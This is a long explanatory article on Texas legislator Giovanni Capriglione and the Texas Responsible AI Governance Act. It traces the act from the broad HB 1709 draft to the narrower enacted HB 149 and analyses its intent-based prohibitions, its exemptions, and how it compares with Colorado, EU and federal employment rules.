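# Giovanni Capriglione and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act

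## Capriglione's technology laws and his approach to regulating AI

Giovanni Capriglione is a Republican member of the Texas House of Representatives who wrote the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), a state law in force since January 1, 2026. The law forbids people to make or use AI systems for a short list of harmful purposes, including unlawful discrimination and sexual deepfakes of children, and it puts extra duties on state agencies. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Capriglione first filed a much broader bill, HB 1709, in December 2024. He replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22, 2025. By then Capriglione had been writing technology laws for several years, and some of TRAIGA's mechanisms come from those earlier laws.

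Capriglione studied physics at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and earned an MBA at Santa Clara University. According to Texas Policy Research's *State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione*, he worked for computer engineering companies specializing in semiconductor design and internet products, and then in private equity. Since January 2013 he has represented District 98, which covers suburbs around Southlake, between Dallas and Fort Worth. He has chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, and in 2025 he also chaired the House's new Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which took testimony on HB 149.

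Capriglione will not be in office to look after the law once his term ends in January 2027. The Texas Tribune reported that he said in June 2025 he would run again, then announced on July 22, a month after Abbott signed TRAIGA, that he would not. Capriglione (2025), in *Statement from State Representative Giovanni Capriglione*, listed "smart and responsible AI regulation" among the things he had fought for and said he had accomplished what he set out to do. His elected successor is Armin Mizani, the mayor of Keller, whom he beat in a 2018 primary.

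### The Texas calendar and some legal terms

The part-time Texas legislature holds one regular session of at most 140 days, starting in January of each odd-numbered year, and any bill that has not passed by the end fails. Between sessions, committees hold hearings and members draft bills for the next one. On this schedule, Capriglione passed laws in 2023, gathered opinions in 2024 and returned with AI bills in 2025. The next regular session, the first in which lawmakers can amend TRAIGA, opens in January 2027, as he leaves office.

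AI laws usually divide responsibility between a developer, who makes a system, and a deployer, who uses it. A software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a developer, and a hospital that uses the program to screen nurses is a deployer. If the hospital sets the program to mark down women, that is intentional discrimination. If nobody intended to discriminate, but the program learned from past hiring and still rejects women far more often than men, lawyers call that disparate impact, which means a practice that seems neutral harms one protected group more than others. A regulator can start a disparate impact case from the outcomes alone, while a case about intent requires evidence of what somebody was trying to do.

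Preemption occurs when a law from a higher level of government overrides one from a lower level. Congress can override a state's AI law, and a state can override a city's.

### The 2023 privacy law

HB 4, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, applies to most companies that do business in Texas and handle personal data, with a broad exemption for small businesses. It gives Texans the right to learn whether a company holds data about them, and to see, correct, delete and get a copy of that data. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on credit, housing or jobs.

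Companies may collect only the data reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed. They need consent to process sensitive data, such as health details or precise location, and must assess their riskier processing in writing. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules; consumers cannot sue. He must first give the company written notice and 30 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, it faces a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

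TRAIGA reuses the privacy law's enforcement terms. Only the attorney general can enforce it, he must give notice before suing, and private suits are not allowed. TRAIGA doubles the time allowed to fix violations to 60 days. In *Issues*, Capriglione's campaign called the privacy protections the strongest in the nation. That claim is overstated, since California has a privacy agency and lets consumers sue over some data breaches.

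The right to opt out of profiling is arguably the first rule on private AI decisions that Capriglione put into Texas law. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports noted in testimony to a House committee in 2024 that it was unclear how such opt-outs should be carried out under both European law and the new Texas act.

### HB 2060 and the 2023 advisory council

His other law of that session dealt with the state's own use of AI. More than a third of Texas agencies already used some form of AI by 2022, according to a survey by the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency. The best-known example was Larry, a Texas Workforce Commission chatbot that had answered more than 21 million questions about unemployment claims before a 2023 upgrade. Nobody closely tracked what else agencies were using. In Undark's *In Texas, Use of AI in Government Comes Under Scrutiny* (2024), a republished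 Texas Tribune story, Capriglione said he wanted agencies "to be creative" and go well beyond chatbots, but he worried about systems running on poor data and said, "We're gonna have to set some rules."

HB 2060 set almost none. It created a temporary council and made agencies report to it. The full text, in AGORA's *Texas AI advisory council* (2023), gives the council seven seats: one member of each legislative chamber, the head of the Department of Information Resources, and four people whom the governor picks for their knowledge of ethics, AI, law enforcement and constitutional rights. Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker, who carried the bill in the Senate, chaired it together. DeShong, in *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council*, listed the others:

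- Amanda Crawford, head of the Department of Information Resources
- Mark Stone, chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System
- Angela Wilkins, who ran a computing and AI institute at Rice University
- Dean Teffer, technology chief of a cybersecurity company
- John Bash, a former US attorney

By July 1, 2024, each executive and legislative agency had to submit an inventory of its automated decision systems, meaning algorithms that make or support government decisions. For each system, the agency had to list the vendor, the input data, the costs, and whether the system made final decisions or only advised a human. It also had to state whether the system had been independently tested, had a known bias, or had not been tested for bias. The law's purpose was to gather information, so an agency could answer "untested" and still comply fully. It passed the House 137 to 10 and the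 Senate 30 to 1.

According to DeShong's *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories*, the council heard from eleven agencies in the spring of 2024, including the prison system, the child protection agency and the attorney general's office. A privacy attorney for the Department of Information Resources said in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers and agency leaders experiment, ponder policies for an AI future* (2024) that some agencies had very restrictive rules, while others were very open to staff using generative AI. The council had to report to the legislature by December 1, 2024, on the inventories, government AI's effects on residents' liberty, finances and privacy, and policies to keep agencies' systems from discriminating unfairly. The council ceased to exist a month later, as HB 2060 provided.

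In late 2024, Capriglione was not the only Texas Republican who wanted AI rules for companies. The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce, chaired by Republican Charles Schwertner, had been asked to follow the council's findings during the interim. That December, its *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024) recommended a code of conduct for agencies' use of AI and a public report from each agency every two years. For the private sector, it went further, recommending bias audits of all algorithms in health care, finance, employment and insurance, and a right to appeal AI-driven decisions to a human. Schwertner later carried the much narrower HB 149 through the Senate.

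### Building a bill between sessions

Capriglione's preparation began on January 22, 2024, when his caucus issued a request for information, with answers due by March 15. In April the House speaker, Dade Phelan, made him chair of a five-member select committee on AI, which held its first hearing on April 29. The committee's staff opened the hearing with AI clones of the members' voices and used a language model to summarize five and a half hours of testimony for the write-up.

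The *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), from the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, presents the views of both industry and advocacy witnesses. Renzo Soto of TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted legal limits only on specific high-risk uses and preferred a single federal framework. Brookman asked for routine bias audits and a right to opt out of AI decisions and appeal them. As an example of disparate impact, he cited Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm, which favored lighter-skinned people although nobody had intended it to. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that anyone denied a job, mortgage or apartment because of an AI decision should get an explanation of the factors behind it. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, was warier of legislation and cautioned against deepfake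 laws broad enough to criminalize parody.

The committee endorsed none of these proposals individually but urged the House to consider many of them seriously, both for a statewide framework and for single-subject bills. It met again on October 1, and at the end of that month Capriglione emailed a 41-page draft to interested parties. The draft regulated only high-risk systems, those with the potential to affect individual rights, a central choice that GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* traced to the January request for information. TechNet had also favored regulating only high-risk systems. But the draft's requirements for those systems were demanding, and its repeated assessments of discrimination risk were much closer to what Brookman had asked for.

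The draft also took its definition of AI from HB 2060. Capriglione's committee traced that wording to a 2019 European Union expert group. It covers systems that both perceive an environment and learn by analyzing the effects of their earlier actions, so read literally it might exclude a model that stops learning after release. The committee had noted that newer state laws tended to use the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In HB 149, the Texas Legislature switched to similar wording, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs.

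### The multistate working group

While he was drafting, Capriglione also sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which brought together more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets more than 90 percent of its funding from the private sector, convened the group. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), lawmakers set the agenda and the forum's staff acted as neutral facilitators, with some sessions open to outside experts and others closed. James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat, was the chair, and Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Democrat behind the first comprehensive state AI law, was another member. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the group promised draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025 and said that a bill from one member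 did not imply endorsement by the others.

Free-market groups saw a campaign to spread one kind of regulation from state to state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media in January 2025, and Texas's US senator Ted Cruz accused the Forum of hiding its part in shaping AI policy. *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, a press report that R Street excerpted, reports that consumer groups disliked the bills too, objecting that companies could escape the requirements through "sufficient human review", which might mean one employee rubber-stamping a machine's output. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* criticizes the Texas and Connecticut proposals and the multistate group's own framework for overbroad exemptions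 and defenses and for lacking a right to sue.

Polonetsky withdrew the Forum from the group on February 25, 2025. He denied that it had played any role in the Texas bill, and wrote that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support his denial, since Capriglione circulated his draft more than two months before the group's models were due. The denial covers only the Forum, however. The legislators met regularly, and one of them had just passed a law on high-risk AI in Colorado, so they could have borrowed from each other without the Forum's help. The group continued, and in May 2025 some of its members were preparing a letter against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*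 (2025).

### AI training for government employees

In the 2025 session Capriglione also passed HB 3512, which requires AI training for much of the public workforce. Its backers justified the bill by saying that many people do not know how to use AI accurately and usefully, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3512* requires state employees who use a computer for at least 25 percent of their duties, and all elected and appointed officers of state agencies, to take a certified AI course every year. The same rule applies to local government employees and officials who meet that threshold and have access to a local government computer system or database. In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator must take the training annually, and the district decides about everyone else. The Department of Information Resources must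 certify at least five courses a year, each the same length as the cybersecurity training that Texas already required.

Capriglione added AI to an existing training mandate and kept its penalty. A local government that skips the training must repay any state criminal justice grant and cannot get another for two years. Agencies have to verify that people finished the course, but the law includes no measure of what they learned. The law took effect on September 1, 2025. In a companion act, HB 2818, the Texas Legislature set up an AI division inside the Department of Information Resources to help agencies modernize old systems.

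### His case for regulating early, and what changed

Capriglione explained his thinking most fully to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, in June 2025. He thought states were writing AI laws partly because they recognized that they had been late on consumer privacy, and he wanted Texas to have basic guardrails while the technology was still changing. In May 2024 he had told interested parties that the federal government could not and would not act, and that without one comprehensive Texas bill, a patchwork of smaller bills and local rules would fill the gap. A year later he opposed the federal moratorium for similar reasons.

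The lesson from privacy is less straightforward than he made it sound, because acting late had an advantage. By mid-2023 about ten states had passed general privacy laws, and Texas could copy wording that others had tried. He had fewer laws to draw on for AI. IAPP counted only California, Colorado and Utah as having broad AI laws before Texas. Colorado's, the one built around high-risk systems, had not taken effect, so moving early meant borrowing from an untested model.

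He also held that government should face tighter limits than business. His laws HB 2060, HB 3512 and HB 2818 reflect this view, since all three concern the public sector. He explained to IAPP that restricting the government's use of AI is "actually easier to get done because it's a public process," and that each agency can write its own policy to suit its risks. For private companies, the aim was to stop them from knowingly deploying systems that harm consumers.

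The word "knowingly" marks a change in Capriglione's position. The October 2024 draft required companies with high-risk systems to check for discrimination in advance and report what they found, whether or not anyone intended harm. Reform Austin reported that he promoted HB 1709, the bill that grew out of that draft, as a "blueprint for responsible AI use" for other states and nations. Six months later, he told IAPP that he had not wanted to be "overburdensome", and he said that Texas's law, unlike Colorado's, targeted the misuse of AI rather than high-risk uses as such.

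## The first bill, HB 1709, and how it became HB 149

Capriglione filed HB 1709 on December 23, 2024. Its main part, which closely followed Colorado's 2024 AI act, would have put duties on companies whose AI systems strongly influence important decisions about people. The bill would also have banned some uses of AI, mostly in language from the European Union's AI Act. HB 149 dropped nearly all the duties and kept a shorter list of bans, some of which apply only to government.

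### Which systems counted as high-risk

*H.B. No. 1709* classified an AI system as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A consequential decision was one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, any of thirteen things. Eight match Colorado's list: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Capriglione added criminal sentencing and parole, home utilities, transportation, elections, and "constitutionally protected services or products", a term the bill did not define.

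A factor was substantial only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. Colorado's test was looser, since an AI output only had to assist the decision and be capable of changing it. Suppose a loan officer looks at an applicant's AI credit score, income and debts. Under the Texas bill, the scoring system would have been high-risk only if the score counted for more than either the income or the debts. Loan officers rarely write down such weights, so a cautious bank might have treated the system as high-risk anyway.

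The bill named nineteen kinds of technology, including spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, that were not high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. But no system was high-risk without meeting that test, so the list exempted nothing. The bill also defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, as Texas's privacy law does. Because the bill's duties protected consumers, an employer could have argued that job applicants had no protection, even though the bill listed employment among consequential decisions.

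### Duties of developers, distributors and deployers

HB 1709 would have required everyone who made, sold or used a high-risk AI system to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined that as any discrimination by a deployed AI system that existing state or federal law forbids. Reasonable care is a negligence standard, so a company could have broken the rule without meaning to discriminate. A company that carried out its other duties would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

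Those other duties depended on the company's role:

- A developer had to give each deployer a written "High-Risk Report" on the system's proper uses, known limitations, performance, training data and discrimination risks. If the system broke the rules, the developer had to fix, withdraw or recall it.
- A distributor, meaning a company that sells someone else's system, had to pull a noncompliant product from the market and tell the developer.
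- A deployer had to suspend a noncompliant system, assess its impact every year and report any discrimination it discovered.

Developers and deployers also needed a risk management policy that took account of guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A distributor or deployer that put its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modified it, also took on the developer's duties. That rule, the distributor's role, and the duty to withdraw or recall come from the EU act. The reasonable care standard and the impact assessments come from Colorado.

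An impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its performance, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them. The deployer had to repeat it annually and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep it for three years after last using the system. The attorney general could demand to see it. But a company that built a high-risk system for its own use did not have to produce an assessment unless it also supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. Colorado has a similar exception, but only for the documents a developer writes for its customers. Under the Texas bill, the main check on discrimination would have applied to a large bank that bought a lending model but not to one that built its own.

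HB 1709 required that consumers receive a notice before or during any interaction with a high-risk system. The notice had to describe the system's purpose, the decision at stake, the factors involved and the part humans played. The duty applied only to systems "intended to interact with consumers", so a model that scored applications in the background might not have triggered it. A consumer whose health, safety or fundamental rights were harmed by a decision could appeal it and get an explanation of the AI's role. The bill did not name anyone to hear the appeal or set a deadline for it.

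### Banned uses and exemptions

The bans applied to AI systems in general, whether or not they were high-risk. HB 1709 prohibited:

- manipulating people into significantly harmful decisions through subliminal or deceptive techniques
- giving people social scores based on their behavior or personal characteristics
- identifying individuals with systems built from biometric data and images gathered online
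- inferring traits such as race, religion or political opinions from biometric data
- exploiting characteristics such as age, disability or economic situation to distort someone's behavior harmfully
- producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes

All but the last of the bans have close counterparts in the EU act. Two of them, on manipulation and on exploiting personal characteristics, covered systems with a harmful "effect" as well as those with a harmful objective. The ban on sexual material was broader still, covering any system "capable of producing" it. Read literally, that wording could have outlawed general-purpose image generators, since it is hard to prove that one can never produce an illegal picture.

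The bill exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, from the whole chapter. In some industries that definition includes firms with several hundred employees. Open-source developers were exempt if they published the model's weights and took reasonable steps to prevent high-risk use. But the bill's definition of open source also required detailed information about the training data, which many developers of downloadable models do not publish.

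### What changed between October and December

Capriglione narrowed the bill before he filed it. The *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the draft he circulated on October 28, 2024, treated a system as high-risk if it was merely a "contributing factor" in a consequential decision, which included anything intended to be considered alongside other criteria. It required impact assessments twice a year and trained human overseers for consequential decisions. It also banned AI that could infer a person's emotions without express consent, a much broader rule than the EU's, which covers only workplaces and schools. HB 1709 dropped the emotion ban and the requirement for human overseers.

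The draft's definition of algorithmic discrimination was nearly identical to Colorado's and expressly included unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment. The filed bill omitted "impact", but it still covered disparate impact where existing law already prohibited it, as in much of employment law.

Accounts of HB 1709 differ on whether it let consumers sue. The October draft let them sue only over banned uses, and a consumer who won could get a court order and legal costs but no damages. HB 1709 replaced that section with the right to an appeal and an explanation. It gave enforcement to the attorney general and created no private right to sue but, unlike the enacted law, did not expressly rule one out.

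Not every change favored business. The minimum and maximum fines for ordinary violations rose tenfold, to between $50,000 and $100,000 each.

### The objections to HB 1709

By early January the bill was drawing national attention. Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that critics warned it would "stall" American AI progress, and compared the dispute to the one over an AI bill that California's governor had vetoed in September.

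Dean Ball, a policy writer then at the free-market Mercatus Center, objected to the bill's scope and thought it conflicted with Republican priorities. The text supports his objection to its scope, mainly because the bans meant that even a company with no high-risk system had to worry about what its models could produce. He also had a point about priorities, since a Republican was proposing to bring rules from Colorado Democrats and from Brussels to Texas. Capriglione answered that one law would prevent a patchwork of rules, and HB 1709 did override local rules on high-risk systems, but a narrower law could do that equally well.

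The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would cover tools that only assist a human decision. This was true of the October draft, which covered a tool even if its output was just one criterion among several. It was much less true of the filed bill, which covered a tool only if its output outweighed every other factor. But the weight of each factor was still hard to prove, and a company that guessed wrong risked a large fine.

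The Texas Civil Justice League, a business-backed group that seeks to limit lawsuits, complained that companies could not tell when they would be liable. Some of the drafting supports this complaint. A deployer could become a developer by making a change that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination", which is hard to judge in advance. One clause required the deployer to shut the system down if a developer discovered a banned use, but did not specify how the deployer would find out. But the bill gave companies 30 days to fix a violation after written notice, so an honest mistake need not have led to a fine. The League was still unhappy in May 2025, when it described the much narrower HB 149 as regulating "anybody who deploys an AI system for use in the world".

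Business groups also objected to the cost. The bill limited it somewhat by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems and by accepting an assessment done for another law if it was similar enough. The burden would probably have been heaviest for midsize companies that bought their software, because they were too big for the small-business exemption and could not use the exception for systems built in-house. Capriglione told NY1 (2025) in April, when he was defending HB 149, that the work had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and significant risks. The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI legislation, also presented the revised bill as one that would let the young industry grow.

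Consumer groups thought HB 1709 was too weak. Their complaint about "sufficient human review" seems overstated. The phrase appeared in an exemption for tools that look for patterns or deviations in past decisions, and that exemption would not have covered a system that scored new applicants. The exception for companies that built their own systems was a bigger gap.

### The refiled bill

National politics changed quickly after Capriglione filed HB 1709. On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and three days later he ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. That week, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data center project of up to $500 billion whose first site was in Abilene, Texas. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Capriglione,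 a Republican, now had a bill modeled on Colorado's AI law that conflicted with the position of his own party's White House.

On March 14 Capriglione filed HB 149, which dropped HB 1709's category of high-risk systems, along with the duty of reasonable care, the reports and the impact assessments. It also dropped a grant program for AI job training and new privacy rights that would have let people learn whether a company used their data in AI and opt out of having it sold for that purpose. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as he filed it, shows signs of haste. It defines "personal data" twice, and its section on the limits of the AI council's authority breaks off mid-sentence.

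This version also added a ban on online services using AI to block, demonetize or "debank" users over their political speech. Texas was already defending a 2021 law against social media censorship in court. The March bill kept the consumer's right to an appeal and an explanation, and extended it from high-risk systems to all AI. The text that the House passed in April omitted both provisions, barred private lawsuits, and exempted insurers from the discrimination ban if insurance law already covered them.

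The table compares the two earlier versions with the enacted law, now in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*.

| Provision | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | AI is a contributing factor | AI outweighs every other factor | No such category |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | None |
| Discrimination | Unlawful treatment or impact | Whatever existing law forbids | Intentional only |
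| Notice to consumers | For high-risk systems | For high-risk systems | From government agencies and in health care |
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned | Banned for government only |
| Identifying people from online images | Capturing biometric data banned | Banned | Banned for government only, with conditions |
| Consumer appeal and explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private lawsuits | Over banned uses | Not provided | Expressly barred |
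| Small businesses | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Local rules overridden | On high-risk AI | On high-risk AI | On all AI |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine per ordinary violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $10,000–$12,000 |

The enacted law is broader than HB 1709 in that it covers small businesses and overrides every local rule on the use of AI. It keeps the earlier bill's top fine of $200,000 but applies it to violations that a court finds uncurable.

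TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) describes the key elements of HB 149 as largely limited to AI that government agencies develop or deploy. That description fits the provisions on social scoring and biometric identification, but the bans on intentional discrimination, sexual deepfakes and encouraging self-harm also apply to private companies.

HB 149 dropped the duties modeled on Colorado's law but includes some of that law's legal defenses. It added a defense, much like Colorado's, for companies that find their own violations through testing or internal review. The enacted law also still presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires anyone to use reasonable care.

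### Passage through the House and Senate

HB 149 had sponsors from both parties and passed easily. LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) records a House committee hearing on March 26 and a House vote of 146 to 3 on April 23.

The Senate Business and Commerce Committee then approved its own version 11 to 0. The Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025) treats federally insured banks as complying with the discrimination ban if they follow banking law. The League credited this committee with also exempting insurers, but the House had already done so. Under the Senate version, companies that fixed a violation no longer had to tell the person who had complained. The committee also narrowed a ban on chatbots that simulate sexual conduct while posing as a child, from any system "capable of" such conversations in the House text to systems that engage in them.

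On May 23 Senator Schwertner offered three amendments on the floor, and the chamber adopted them all without objection, according to the Texas *Senate Journal* (2025). One excluded hospital districts and public institutions of higher education from the definition of a "governmental entity". This frees them from the bans on social scoring and biometric identification, which apply only to governmental entities. It may not free them from having to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, because that duty falls on a "governmental agency", a term the chapter does not define. Another amendment let state agencies put off any new duty that the legislature had not specifically funded. Under the third, the law's ban on AI built solely to violate constitutional rights creates no new rights.

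The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 that day. The House accepted the Senate's changes on May 30 by 121 to 17, with 14 more votes against than in April. The roll call does not record members' reasons. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* described the law as a possible model for other Republican states.

### Why the bill shrank

TCAI reported that HB 1709 had met "aggressive pushback" from the technology industry and free-market groups. That pushback could explain most of the cuts, since companies would have had to pay for the assessments, reports and notices. It does not explain the viewpoint ban, which would have burdened large online platforms. It also does not explain why small businesses lost their exemption, unless Capriglione thought a law with so few duties no longer needed one.

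The change in national politics better explains the viewpoint ban and the rule that discrimination must be intentional, since many conservatives object to disparate impact claims. The timing also fits, because Capriglione refiled less than eight weeks after Trump took office. But he had already removed private lawsuits and the explicit reference to "impact" by December, after the election but before the inauguration. The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws cannot have caused the refiling, because it emerged only in May.

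It seems likely that Capriglione still wanted a risk-based law when he filed HB 1709 in December and gave it up during the winter, when industry opposition and the new administration's policy both made it harder to pass. Supporters of HB 149 instead described a process of building consensus. The Texas Public Policy Foundation called the bill the result of years of work by Capriglione and hundreds of stakeholders, and he said he had not wanted to overburden companies. That account doesn't fit well with HB 1709, which had annual assessments and fines ten times higher even after two months of comments on his draft.

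## What the enacted law forbids and requires

TRAIGA applies to anyone who does business or advertises in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. Most of its prohibitions apply to both private companies and government, but two apply only to government. Nearly all the prohibitions depend on the developer's or deployer's intent. The act also requires some people to disclose their use of AI, and it amends an older Texas law on fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans.

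### Prohibitions that bind everyone

The Texas Legislature put the prohibitions in chapter 552 of the Business and Commerce Code. No person may:

- develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes
- develop or deploy one with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution
- develop or deploy one "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, such as a race, sex, religion or age group
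- develop or distribute one with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes
- "intentionally develop or distribute" one that describes or simulates sexual conduct in text chats while posing as a child

The ban on encouraging crime covers any crime, however minor. Taken literally, it would apply to an activist group whose chatbot urged supporters to trespass at a protest. But courts would probably read the ban more narrowly than it is worded, because the First Amendment protects much speech that encourages lawbreaking and the chapter rules out any interpretation that would adversely affect free speech.

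The ban on impairing constitutional rights covers private companies but will probably have little effect on them. Most constitutional rights limit only the government, so a company that deletes a user's posts does not usually violate the First Amendment. The House adopted this clause in an amendment that struck more than a page of the committee's text.

The two bans on sexual content apply to people who develop or distribute a system, but not to those who only use one. Someone who makes an illegal deepfake with an ordinary image generator may be committing a crime under the Penal Code, but does not violate TRAIGA. The ban on chatbots that pose as children has no exception for police work. A company that sold police a decoy chatbot for catching predators could violate the ban if the decoy took part in sexual conversations.

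### Prohibitions that bind only government

A governmental entity may not use AI to give people a social score based on their behavior or personal characteristics if the score could lead to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context, treatment out of proportion to the behavior, or a violation of legal rights. A city that used residents' social media posts to decide who got a building permit first would probably break this rule. A tax office that used late payments to choose whom to audit probably would not, because the behavior and the consequence are closely related.

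Government also may not use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered online or from other public sources, without that person's consent. But this ban applies only if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has under the federal or state constitution or another law, so it adds little to existing limits on government.

The definition of biometric data narrows the ban further by excluding photographs, videos and any data generated from them. The ban seems not to cover one of the most common police uses of facial recognition, which is comparing a still from a security camera with the state's driver's license photos. Face measurements taken from those pictures are not biometric data, and license photos do not come from a public source.

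### What the state must prove about intent

The different phrases about intent make some of the bans much harder to enforce than others.

"Intentionally aims" requires proof that someone wanted the system to encourage the harm. That proof could come from internal messages, marketing or the chatbot's written instructions. If a companion chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide because its maker trained it carelessly, the maker has not violated this ban. The case is harder if a company reads the logs, sees its chatbot encouraging self-harm and leaves it running, because the company knows about the harm but may not be aiming to encourage it.

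"With the intent" is an easier standard to meet than "sole intent", because discrimination can be one of several purposes. An employer that sets a program to reject women intends to discriminate, even if its motive is to save on maternity leave.

"Sole intent" is the hardest to prove, since any other genuine purpose defeats the claim. The maker of a general image generator can point to millions of harmless pictures, even if it knows some users make illegal ones. Even the maker of an app that digitally undresses people could say it meant the app for consenting adults. HB 1709 was too broad instead, because it would have banned any system capable of producing such images.

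It is unclear how much "intentionally" covers in the ban on chatbots that pose as children. It could require that the developer meant the chatbot to have sexual conversations while posing as a child, or only that the developer deliberately released a chatbot that turns out to do so. The second reading would put developers of general-purpose chatbots at legal risk whenever users prompted the chatbots into that role.

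For discrimination, the law adds that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent. Statistics can still support a case alongside other evidence, such as an email in which a manager welcomes the effect. Evidence that a company knew about a disparity might not be enough. In a 1979 equal protection case, the US Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts adopt that test, a company could learn that its program rejects far more women than men and keep using it because it is cheap, without violating TRAIGA. Capriglione's stated aim was to stop companies from knowingly deploying harmful systems, but the enacted law generally requires more than knowledge.

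The statute forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, whether or not the system has rejected anyone yet. It does not mention an adverse outcome. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter standard, in which Texas requires "both intent and adverse outcome" for discrimination claims.

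### The exceptions for insurers and banks

The insurers' exemption from the discrimination ban also covers companies that develop AI for them. The exemption applies only to insurance services, so it does not cover an insurer's own hiring.

A federally insured bank is protected if it complies with "all federal and state banking laws and regulations". Read literally, this means a bank could lose the protection over a violation unrelated to AI. But the protection is not limited to banking services, so a bank that met the condition could apparently rely on it for a hiring program. That is odd because banking law has little to do with how banks choose their staff.

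### A résumé screener under six sets of rules

Suppose a company with 300 employees uses a program to screen résumés from 100 men and 100 women. The program passes 60 of the men and 30 of the women, and there is no evidence that the company or the software's developer wanted that result. The table shows how each of six sets of rules would treat these facts if it applied.

| Rules | Is the gap itself unlawful? | Main duties | Status |
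|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA | No | None in advance | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Existing US employment law | Yes, unless the employer can justify the screening | Justify the screening if challenged | In force |
| HB 1709 | Only where existing law forbids it | Assess the program every year and report discrimination | Did not pass |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Only where existing law forbids it | Assess the program, notify applicants and explain decisions | Repealed before it took effect |
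| Colorado's SB 189 | Left to existing law | Notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Left to equality law | Developer checks for bias; employer oversees the program and informs applicants | Hiring rules first due August 2026; delay proposed |

Under TRAIGA, the attorney general would need evidence that the company intended to discriminate, in addition to the gap in pass rates. The law does not require the company to compare pass rates, so the company might never discover the gap. The law's definition of "consumer" also excludes people acting in an employment context. The ban on discrimination still protects job applicants because it does not use that word, but the law's complaint system is for consumers.

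Existing employment law is much stricter. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers with at least 15 employees and prohibits unjustified disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. Federal guidelines from 1978 use a rule of thumb that compares the groups' pass rates:

30% ÷ 60% = 50%

A result below 80 percent suggests a disparate impact. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap here, because a program that treated men and women alike would produce one this large in only about one of every 50,000 batches of this size. The employer would then have to show that the screening is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if the employer did so, the applicants could win by identifying an equally effective method that rejected fewer women and that the employer refused to adopt. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority,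 but applicants can still sue. TRAIGA does not change this, because its clause on disparate impact applies only to its own discrimination ban.

Under HB 1709, the program would have been high-risk because it decided by itself who went forward. The company would probably have compared pass rates for the yearly assessment, although its lawyers could have argued that job applicants were not consumers. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, compared the bill's approach to European-style regulation.

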